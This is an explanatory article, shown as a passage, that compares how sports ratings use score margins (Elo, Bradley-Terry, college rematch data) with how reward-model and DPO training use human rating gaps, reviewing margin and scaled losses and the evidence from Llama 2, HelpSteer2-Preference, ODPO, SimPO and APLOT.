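# Score Margins in Sports Ratings and Rating Gaps in Reward Learning

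## Ratings from paired comparisons, in sport and in reward learning

Sports rating systems use a team's results to give it a single number, and predict the winner of a game from the difference between the two teams' numbers. Language model developers use a similar method when they train on human preferences. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. From many such pairs, a reward model learns to give each response a numerical score. In both fields, a record of winners alone omits how large each difference was. A basketball team can win by 3 points or by 30, and a rater can find one response slightly better or much better. The score margin is the number of points between the two teams. In reward learning, the rating gap is how much better the rater judges the preferred response to be.

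Sports analysts have tried many ways of using score margins, and their experience may help anyone deciding how much a rating gap should count in reward learning. How much it helps depends on how similar the two problems are. They share almost the same mathematics, but their data are somewhat less alike.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo update

Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It assigns each competitor a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so a team with three times its opponent's strength should win three games in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, turns this into

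P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a running version of the same idea. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form. Counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the expected result for A is

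E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S(A) − E(A)), where S(A) is the actual result and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The 400 is a convention that makes a lead of 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Dividing Elo ratings by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, gives Bradley-Terry scores.

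Suppose a team rated 1650 plays a team rated 1400, with K = 20. The difference is 250 points, 10^(−250/400) is 0.237, and the favourite's expected result is 1/1.237, or 0.808. If the favourite wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.808) = 3.8 points, and the ratings become 1653.8 and 1396.2. If it loses, it drops 20 × 0.808 = 16.2 points, and the ratings become 1633.8 and 1416.2. As long as the 0.808 is right, the favourite's rating stays the same on average, because the likely small gain offsets the unlikely large loss. Morse derives this balance in *Autocorrelation in Elo ratings* and observes that weighting games by score margin upsets it. Plain Elo has no such weighting, so the favourite gains 3.8 points whether it wins by 1 or by 40.

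### The same step in training a reward model

The Elo update is a step of gradient descent, a standard method of statistical fitting. When A beats B, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is small if A's predicted chance of winning was high and large if it was low. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so a gradient step, which moves each score a little in the direction that lowers the loss, raises r(A) by μ(1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))) and lowers r(B) by the same amount, where μ is the learning rate. Multiplying these changes by 173.7 converts them back to Elo points and gives the Elo update with K = 173.7μ. A K of 20 therefore corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.115.

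Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that the Elo update exactly matches a gradient step only when the expected result follows the logistic curve. Elo's own book used the normal distribution, for which the update only approximates a gradient step, though the difference matters little in practice. A 2019 blog post, *FiveThirtyEight's Elo Ratings and Logistic Regression*, tested the link on professional basketball. It gave each team a variable, coded the home team as +1 and the visitors as −1, and fitted a logistic regression to each team's last 30 games. Multiplying the coefficients by 173 and adding 1500 put them on the Elo scale. The resulting ratings correctly predicted 66.8% of winners, against 66.4% for the Elo ratings from the news site FiveThirtyEight.

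A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Its standard loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the scores of the preferred response and the other one, given the prompt. The quantity inside the brackets is the reward difference. Apart from the names, this is the loss for a game that A won. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used it to teach simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long, drew the comparison with chess ratings themselves. They also made one amendment, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under the pure logistic curve the chance of an upset shrinks towards zero as the reward difference grows, whereas people go on making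 slips at a steady rate however obvious the answer.

DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) labels its reward models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models". Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) equates one unit of reward difference with about 174 Elo points, the same constant as before. In that paper's tests of reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the share of pairs on which model and rater agreed rose with the reward difference very nearly as the logistic function predicts. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

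The favourite's lead of 250 Elo points corresponds to a reward difference of 1.44. If the rater prefers the response that the model scores higher, the gradient is multiplied by 0.19; if the rater prefers the other response, it is multiplied by 0.81. These factors are the 3.8 and 16.2 points of the worked example, divided by K. Unlike an Elo update, which changes only two stored ratings, a training step changes parameters that the reward model uses to score every response, so a single comparison also shifts the scores of texts that no rater has seen.

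Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on preference pairs. In place of r it uses β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant that governs how far training may pull the two apart:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

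Lambert derives the gradient, which contains the same factor and so gives a large step when the model's implied scores rank the pair the wrong way round. In both losses, the size of the step therefore varies between pairs with the model's error, not with how strongly the rater preferred one response. Developers who want the rating gap to count have to build it into the loss, for instance by subtracting a required margin from the reward difference (a margin loss) or by multiplying the whole loss by a weight (a scaled loss).

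### Where rating gaps come from

A rater can state the gap between two responses directly, by choosing among options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Or the rater can score each response separately, and the developer subtracts one score from the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of rating for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then placed the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

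The stated gaps and the subtracted helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90. That figure probably overstates the agreement between the two methods, because the same people gave both answers within one task. Subtraction also misses some preferences when the gap is small. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which subtraction records as a gap of zero. The methods agreed more closely on large gaps, with 93.4% of strong stated preferences matching a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4. Wang and colleagues report that in early experiments, preferences derived by subtraction were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people who judge responses one at a time don't make the distinctions needed for a side-by-side comparison.

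The rater can also be a language model. The public datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar took their judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, object that this caps the quality of the data at GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, 86.0% on the RewardBench test, and that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Reward models can supply gaps as well. Lambert describes REBEL, a variant of DPO-style training that takes the margin between the two responses from a reward model's scores, so one model is trained on a label that another model predicted.

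Researchers often ignore the rating gap. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce such data to chosen and rejected responses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly each worker preferred the chosen response. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

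### How far the likeness goes

| Sport | Reward learning | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Response to a prompt | A team plays many games; raters compare most responses once |
| Game | Comparison | Teams act on each other; responses are finished texts |
| Score margin | Rating gap | Officials count points; a gap is an opinion on a coarse scale |
| Elo rating | Reward model's score | Elo stores one number per team; a reward model computes the score from the text |
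| Home advantage | Position bias (a lean towards the response in one position) | Playing at home can improve a team's play; position affects only the judge |

Competitors in reward modelling play far fewer games than teams in a sports league. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, is like a league in which each model is a team that plays often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry ratings to 1,795,852 such votes. In reward modelling the competitors are single responses, and there are usually only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons.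 HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, or about 81,000 responses, for which N log N is above 900,000.

Collecting more preference pairs of the same sort would not provide the repeated comparisons found in sport, since each new pair brings two new responses. If every response had its own free score, the loss on an isolated pair would have no minimum and would keep falling as the two scores moved apart. Reward models avoid this because they compute scores from features that many texts share. Sun and colleagues note that sports analysts do the same when they estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or its funding. Repeated games also correct mistaken ratings, which shared features do only partly. If a freak 40-point win inflates a team's rating, that rating will tend to fall over the next few games. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the concern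 that learning from a fixed set of preferences may not allow such correction. A response is not compared again, so only comparisons of similar texts can undo the effect of a mistaken rating gap.

Mistaken gaps are common because raters disagree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged most pairs, and their raw agreement on direction and strength together was 0.489, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, discarded pairs where those three still differed widely, and removed pairs that averaged out to zero. Much of that rise is automatic, since discarding disagreement raises agreement. Raters may also use the scale differently, whereas basketball margins are always counted in points. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor Scale AI supplied the general, science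 and code judgments, which cluster around "better" in either direction. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual judgments, which cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors train their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is sufficient alone, because Scale AI also supplied the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference judgments, which peak at zero, and the code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones.

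A score margin also results from a contest between the two sides. A team with a safe lead can change the margin by resting its best players or by continuing to score to impress people who read the table. Two finished responses cannot affect each other, and the gap between them comes from a third party. The Bradley-Terry model therefore means something different in each setting. In sport, chance enters through how well each side performs on the day. Sun and colleagues derive the reward-model version by giving each response a fixed value and placing the chance in the rater, whose personal bias shifts the comparison. On that reading, a reward difference of 1.44 means that about 81% of raters would choose the higher-rated response.

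In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two responses reflects how widely raters agree on which is better, not how strongly any one rater prefers it, which is what a rating gap measures. If nearly everyone finds one response slightly better, the reward difference should be large even though the rating gaps are small. If raters split almost evenly, it should be close to zero, even if each of them reports a large gap. A large gap may still be good evidence of wide agreement, much as a 30-point win is some evidence that the winner would win again, but the model does not guarantee it. This leaves open when a larger gap should change what a reward model learns, and by how much.

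## How reward learning uses rating gaps

A rating gap m can enter the Bradley-Terry loss in two places: inside the logistic function, as in the margin loss, or in front of the whole loss, as in the scaled loss. With Δr for the reward difference, the formulas are

margin loss = −log σ(Δr − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δr)

The margin loss equals the regular loss when m = 0, and the scaled loss equals it when m = 1. At larger rating gaps, both raise the preferred response's score more strongly than the regular loss does, but the extra increase goes to different pairs.

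### The two gradients

The regular loss has derivative −σ(−Δr) with respect to the reward difference Δr, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). The margin loss replaces Δr with Δr − m, so its derivative is −σ(m − Δr). The scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by m, so its derivative is −m σ(−Δr). A training step raises the reward difference in proportion to the size of the derivative, or step factor.

In the earlier Elo example, the favourite gains 3.8 points for a win under plain Elo. With a gap of 3, the scaled loss triples K, so the favourite gains 11.5 points. The margin loss updates the rating as though the opponent were 3 × 173.7 = 521 points stronger, so the favourite gains 16.5. If the underdog wins with the same gap, the scaled loss gives the larger gain. The underdog gains 16.2 points under plain Elo, 19.8 under the margin loss and 48.5 under the scaled loss. Rating changes are capped at K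 under the margin loss and at m times K under the scaled loss.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues calculated the loss at several reward differences for a pair in which raters call one response much better (m = 3). The table gives these losses, each followed by its step factor.

| Reward difference | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 (step 0.05) | 0.693 (step 0.50) | 0.146 (step 0.14) |
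| 1 | 0.313 (step 0.27) | 2.127 (step 0.88) | 0.940 (step 0.81) |
| −1 | 1.313 (step 0.73) | 4.018 (step 0.98) | 3.940 (step 2.19) |
| −3 | 3.049 (step 0.95) | 6.002 (step 1.00) | 9.146 (step 2.86) |

In the top row, the model already scores the two responses 3 apart, as much as the margin requires. The margin loss is still 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because the formula treats a gap equal to the margin as if the responses were tied. Training therefore keeps widening the gap at half the maximum rate. The scaled loss for the same pair is 0.146, and its training step is less than a third as large.

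The ratio of the margin loss's step factor to the regular loss's is (1 + e^Δr) / (1 + e^(Δr − m)). For m = 3, this ratio is 1.05 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by 3 and 10.5 when it ranks the pair correctly by 3. As Δr grows, the ratio approaches e³, or about 20. The margin loss therefore puts most of its extra training into pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The scaled loss multiplies every step by 3, so it keeps the regular loss's emphasis on mistakes.

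Wang and colleagues make a similar argument from the second row, suggesting that a loss as high as 2.127 on a correct prediction could lead the model to optimise away from that prediction. The margin loss always pushes the pair's own reward difference upwards, so any harm has to be indirect. Because all pairs share the model's parameters, large steps on pairs the model already ranks correctly compete with the steps that would correct mistakes elsewhere.

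The two losses also converge to different reward differences. Suppose that 81% of raters prefer response A to response B, and that all raters state the same gap. Under the scaled loss, the gap multiplies the upward and downward steps equally, so it cancels out, and the reward difference settles at about 1.45, the Bradley-Terry value for 81% agreement. Under the margin loss, the steps balance when 0.81 × σ(m − Δr) = 0.19 × σ(m + Δr), where m is the margin and Δr is the reward difference. This gives a reward difference of 2.2 for m = 1 and 4.2 for m = 3. Read as a Bradley-Terry score, 4.2 would mean that 98% of raters agree. The reward difference therefore no longer matches rater agreement under the margin loss, but it still does under the scaled loss if both groups of raters state equally large gaps.

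Neither loss uses a small gap as evidence that two responses are close in quality. A label of "slightly better" always raises the reward difference, even if the model already scores the two responses ten points apart, because the margin sets a minimum difference but no maximum. Soft labels can reduce an exaggerated difference, and so can ordinal models, which predict the rating category. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each response's score as a random variable and recovers the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

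### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta introduced the margin loss for reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators chose the better of two responses and rated their choice significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta wanted the reward model's scores to be further apart when the responses differed more, and tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each version ranked in the same order as the annotators.

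| Margins, from strongest to weakest rating | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain averages half a point and reaches 1.6 points on the clearest pairs, which Meta thought mattered most for training the chat model. The larger margins raised accuracy slightly more on clear pairs and lowered it slightly on near-ties. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches, so the helpfulness test had at most about 14,000 pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing all three versions on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that figure implies. Even so, a half-point gain from single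 training runs is weak evidence that margins help.

The margin term had a clearer effect on the scores themselves, which became more extreme and formed two separate clusters. Larger margins strengthened the split. The balance equation predicts this, since a margin of 3 raises a reward difference from 1.44 to 4.2. Meta warned that reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which train the chat model to raise its reward scores, can be sensitive to such shifts, and recommended more work on calibration.

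*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that UltraRM, a reward model from the makers of the UltraFeedback dataset, also used a margin term, which the survey writes as αm. The coefficient α is needed to convert m, measured in steps on a rating scale, into units of reward. Meta's larger margins equate "significantly better" with a lead of 521 Elo points and its smaller ones with a lead of 174, and the annotators' instructions give no basis for choosing between them. The scaled loss is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because multiplying all its weights by the same number acts like a change of learning rate, which common optimisers largely cancel, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

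*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into four categories like Meta's. Training with margins based on these categories raised a reward model's accuracy from 60.77% to 61.68% on the dataset's own test pairs, and from 64.26% to 65.56% on pairs labelled by GPT-4. The gains are again about one percentage point, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance.

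A year after Llama 2, Meta removed the margin term from its reward model objective and kept the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but publishes no figures comparing results with and without the term. The explanation is plausible because a model trained on enough comparisons can learn from them which differences in quality raters agree on, so the raters' stated gaps add less.

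Meta still used rating gaps, however. Its annotators continued to grade each preference on four levels, and the researchers trained both the reward model and the chat model only on pairs rated "better" or "significantly better". This filtering is in effect a scaled loss with weights of 0 and 1. It may also help to explain why the margin term was no longer needed. With only the top two ratings left, the margins are nearly the same for every pair, so they provide little information about which pairs differ most.

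### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published the most direct test of the margin loss against the scaled loss, which they introduced in the same paper. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs, with gaps of 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They describe the scaled loss as a form of repeated sampling, in which a pair with a gap of 3 counts as though it appeared three times in the data.

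The researchers ran the comparison from two starting points. In one, they trained the model directly on the preference pairs. In the other, they first trained it to predict the helpfulness rating of single responses, from 0 to 4 (regression pretraining), and then trained it on the pairs. They measured the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score a known better response above a worse one. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories.

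| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| From scratch | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| From scratch | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| After regression | Regular | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| After regression | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
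| After regression | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest in both settings, beating the regular loss by 1.2 points from scratch and by 1.0 after regression. The margin loss tied with the regular loss from scratch and beat it by 0.3 points after regression. The regression model scored 93.0 before training on any pairs, and only the scaled loss improved on that. The researchers then reached 94.1, the highest score on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, by moving the scaled model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them.

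It is hard to say how much of this is chance, because Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. With 2,985 tasks in four categories, an overall score near 92 has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The researchers also retrained their best scaled model without 42 prompts that shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They regard most of those overlaps as harmless, such as a common opening phrase. If they are right, a trivial change to the data moved the score by 0.4. The margin loss's advantage of 0.0 or 0.3 is smaller than either of these amounts, so it could easily be noise. The scaled loss's advantage is two to three times as large and appears from both starting points, so it is probably real, though a few repeated runs could still shrink it considerably.

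The category scores support that caution. When training starts from scratch, the regular and margin losses tie overall, but the margin loss scores 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. After regression pretraining, it scores 0.3 points higher on safety and 0.4 points higher on reasoning. The researchers also used RewardBench both to select the models and to compare the losses, which favours lucky results. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of the model at each, and reported the version with the best RewardBench score.

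Data preparation mattered about as much as the loss. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely, the scaled model's score dropped to 92.7. It dropped further, to 92.3, when they also averaged all the annotations for a pair instead of the three most similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss might do well because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the loss gives slight preferences the least weight. A developer could get part of that benefit by discarding doubtful pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3.

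The experiment is also relevant to the remark by Wang and colleagues that pairs derived from separate ratings train Bradley-Terry models poorly. They repeated the best recipe, regression followed by the scaled loss, with pairs derived by subtraction. The resulting model scored 92.9 instead of 93.7, no better than the regression model alone. The regression stage had already used the same ratings, so the derived pairs contained nothing new and this was not quite a fair test of subtraction. DPO training had no regression stage, so its result is stronger evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, the language model trained on derived pairs had a win rate of 32.6%, against 40.4% for the one trained on stated preferences.

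### Offsets and target margins in DPO

Each of these losses has a DPO counterpart that replaces Δr with the model's implied reward difference. Wang and colleagues tested all three on their preference pairs. Regular, margin and scaled DPO won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On the benchmark Arena Hard, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. The rating gap had no measurable effect in these results. The choice between stated and derived preferences changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost eight points, several times more than the choice of loss did.

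Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) report larger effects in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. Their method, ODPO, subtracts a different offset for each pair, equal to a constant α times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores. The scores can come from people or from an automatic classifier. The paper also gives a statistical interpretation of the margin loss. If each response's reward includes Gumbel-distributed random noise, then σ(Δr − m) is the probability that the noisy reward difference exceeds m. In sport, this corresponds to the chance that a team wins by more than a given handicap. Training with the loss amounts to recording, for example, "much better" as "won by more than 3" and "slightly better" as "won by more than 1", with no upper limit on either.

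In their experiments, Amini and colleagues generally set the offset to the logarithm of the score difference, with α = 1, so the offset is negative when the scores differ by less than 1. In one task, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 2. The offset is at most 0.69 for two reviews of opposite sentiment, which differ by 1 to 2 points, and below −0.69 for two reviews of the same sentiment, which differ by less than half a point. If two reviews differ by only 0.01, the offset is −4.6 and the initial step factor is 0.01, compared with 0.50 in DPO. Near-ties therefore have almost no effect on training, which may account for more of the method's advantage than the modest extra margin required on clear pairs.

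ODPO's advantage in that task was considerable. Amini and colleagues trained models with 14 settings of β and sampled from each with two random seeds. They then looked for the best trade-offs, meaning the results that no other result beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the original model. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a second task, reducing toxic output from the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs. With those amounts of data, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO barely reduced it. ODPO's share of the best trade-offs fell to 57% with 10,000 pairs, which fits Meta's experience that the margin term became less useful as the data grew.

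The test with human ratings gave a weaker result. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with offsets based on people's seven-point quality ratings. The smallest possible difference between unequal ratings is 1, so no offset was negative and near-ties kept their full weight. GPT-4 compared the summaries from ODPO and DPO on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons, an average of 53.6%. Each of the five win rates has a standard error of about five points, and only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

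Some developers subtract a margin without using rating gaps at all. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed DPO in two ways. They replaced the comparison with a reference model by the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and they subtracted a target margin γ that is the same for every pair:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β log π(rejected)/|rejected| − γ)

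Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. Values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. As γ increased, output quality first rose and then fell. SimPO outperformed DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that figure reflects both changes together, not the margin alone.

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a constant like SimPO's γ "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models. But in sport, the home team is known before the game starts, and its advantage is the visitors' disadvantage. SimPO's γ always counts against whichever response the rater preferred. With equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of winning and leaves the other 46% unassigned, which makes no sense as a description of raters. Meng and colleagues justify γ by analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better when training forces a wider separation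 between classes.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that a loss with this fixed margin keeps pushing the two responses apart after the model ranks them correctly, which drives the model towards extreme confidence whether or not the preferred answer is true. The calculation is sound, but DPO's loss never stops pushing either, so the margin changes only the strength of the push. When the two scores are equal, a γ of 1.4 raises the step factor from 0.50 to 0.80. The factor falls back to 0.50 when the preferred response leads by 1.4, and it keeps falling as the lead grows.

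### Adaptive margins and current practice

Since 2024 several researchers have computed margins from the model's own reward differences during training, so raters don't need to state a gap. An early version by Qin and colleagues averages the reward differences in the current batch of pairs. It uses that average as the margin for every pair below it and applies the regular loss to the rest. The average rises as the model separates its scores, and the margin rises with it. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives SimPO a separate margin for each pair. The method keeps a running record of recent reward differences and uses it to redistribute the margins among pairs, while holding their average at a chosen value.

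Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, go furthest from the original idea. Their margin for a pair depends on how similar the responses are in meaning and on how far apart the reward model currently scores them. Each chosen response in a batch has a cost against each rejected one:

cost = ½ × similarity + ½ × (1 − σ(reward difference))

Weights of one half worked best in APLOT's tests. APLOT then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to decide how much each of these costs contributes to a pair's margin. Similar responses that the model barely distinguishes get the largest margins. In Llama 2, such pairs would mostly have had small margins because their rating gaps would have been small. Meta's margins reflect how far apart two responses are, whereas APLOT's focus training on pairs that are difficult for the model. If two responses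 are almost equally good, APLOT requires a separation that raters would not support.

The reported gains are much larger than those from stated gaps. Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 40,000 pairs, and APLOT reached 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the regular loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. They took the two comparison scores from an earlier paper rather than training those models themselves, so set-up differences may account for part of the difference in scores. That paper also reached 70.8 without a margin by adding a DPO loss as a regulariser. The advantage mostly disappears with a stronger base model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with APLOT scored 92.1, while two other models of that size, a Bradley-Terry model and the published Skywork-Reward, scored 91.8 and 92.5. Training Skywork-Reward further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4, but Li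 and colleagues do not report how much the same extra training would have added with the regular loss.

They also tested the losses on 20,000 pairs after corrupting 20% of the labels. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy was 72.4% for the regular loss, 74.0% for the fixed margin and 76.2% for APLOT. The fixed margin's results are inconsistent. On HHH Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it beat the regular loss by 4.7 points in this test but trailed it by 0.5 in the earlier one. That swing is larger than most gains researchers report for margins. The two tests used different training data, but without repeated runs, the effect of the data can't be separated from chance. Evidence from later stages of training is more favourable to APLOT. A language model that Li and colleagues trained with PPO averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks with rewards from APLOT and 56.9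 with rewards from Skywork-Reward.

Practice in 2026 remains divided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents the margin loss as a common extension of reward model training, but its version has the same m for all pairs and so doesn't use rating gaps. Lambert notes that training on the strength of preferences has improved some models. Among recent reward models that use preference strength, *AdaJudge* (2026) has a form of scaled loss that weights each pair by the square root of the preference's magnitude, so a gap of 3 counts about 1.7 times as much as a gap of 1. AdaJudge also multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, where p is the model's predicted probability that the preferred response wins. This shrinks the steps on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence, whereas the margin loss enlarges the steps on those pairs most.

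## How much information a margin carries

Most loss functions that use stated rating gaps improve reward models by about a point, if at all. Either they use the gaps poorly, or the gaps add little information beyond the choice of winner. Sports analysts have examined whether score margins add information beyond who won by comparing how well wins and scores predict other games. A similar check is possible for preference labels.

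### Scores and wins as predictors

In *Ranking rankings*, Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013) built two versions of each of eight ranking methods, one using only wins and losses and one using score margins. They tested all sixteen on 32 seasons of NBA basketball, 112 of Major League Baseball, 22 of college basketball and 56 of college football. They split each season's games into twenty parts, fitted the rankings to nineteen, predicted the games in the twentieth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part (20-fold cross-validation).

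In all four sports, the sixteen versions differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain. In college football and college basketball, the versions that used scores were usually more accurate than those that didn't. The paper's conclusion in favour of scores covers only these two sports, not the professional leagues.

Season length is a likely reason. NBA teams play 82 regular-season games and baseball teams 162, so their win-loss records are already fairly precise. A top-division college football team plays 12 or 13 games, and a men's college basketball team plays 31 or 32 (Feldman 2026, *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*).

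College schedules also contain more mismatches, in which the result alone is less informative. Suppose that the margin between two teams varies around its expected value in a bell curve. Kvam and Sokol, in *A Logistic Regression/Markov Chain Model For NCAA Basketball*, which appeared in 2006, use a standard deviation of about 11 points. The result alone then contains the following share of the information that the margin gives about the difference between the teams:

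share = φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

Here z is the expected margin divided by the standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the favourite's chance of winning.

| Expected margin | Favourite's chance of winning | Information in the result alone | Results worth one margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
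| 11 points | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 22 points | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |

When a 22-point favourite wins, the win provides almost no new information because it was expected, but the margin still shows whether the team did better or worse than expected. The calculation overstates how much information margins carry, because it assumes that every point is equally informative, including those that substitutes score in the last minutes.

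*Introducing Powerwise (PWR)*, a 2025 proposal for choosing college lacrosse's championship field, cites Barrow and colleagues as evidence that score-based methods tend to predict better. It argues that lacrosse teams play too few games for analysts to discard scores. That is a reasonable use of the finding, though the finding would be weaker support for using scores in a long professional season. Feldman adds that predicting results is a different task from deciding which teams deserve a place in a championship. A selection committee may have good reason to ignore an informative margin. A reward model's task, however, is to predict which response people will prefer, so prediction is the right standard for it.

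### What rematches reveal

Kvam and Sokol estimated the probability that a team that wins by x points is better than its opponent. Nobody can observe which team is better, so they looked at whether the same team won when the two met again.

Most pairs of teams in a college basketball conference play twice a season, once on each team's court. Kvam and Sokol collected these pairs from four seasons, 1999–2000 to 2002–03. For each home margin x, which is negative when the home team lost, they calculated the share of home teams that also won the return game away. They counted overtime games as a margin of zero. The raw shares are erratic at the extremes. Only two teams lost at home by 36, for instance, and one of them won the return game. Kvam and Sokol therefore smoothed the shares with a logistic curve:

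s(x) = σ(0.0292x − 0.6228)

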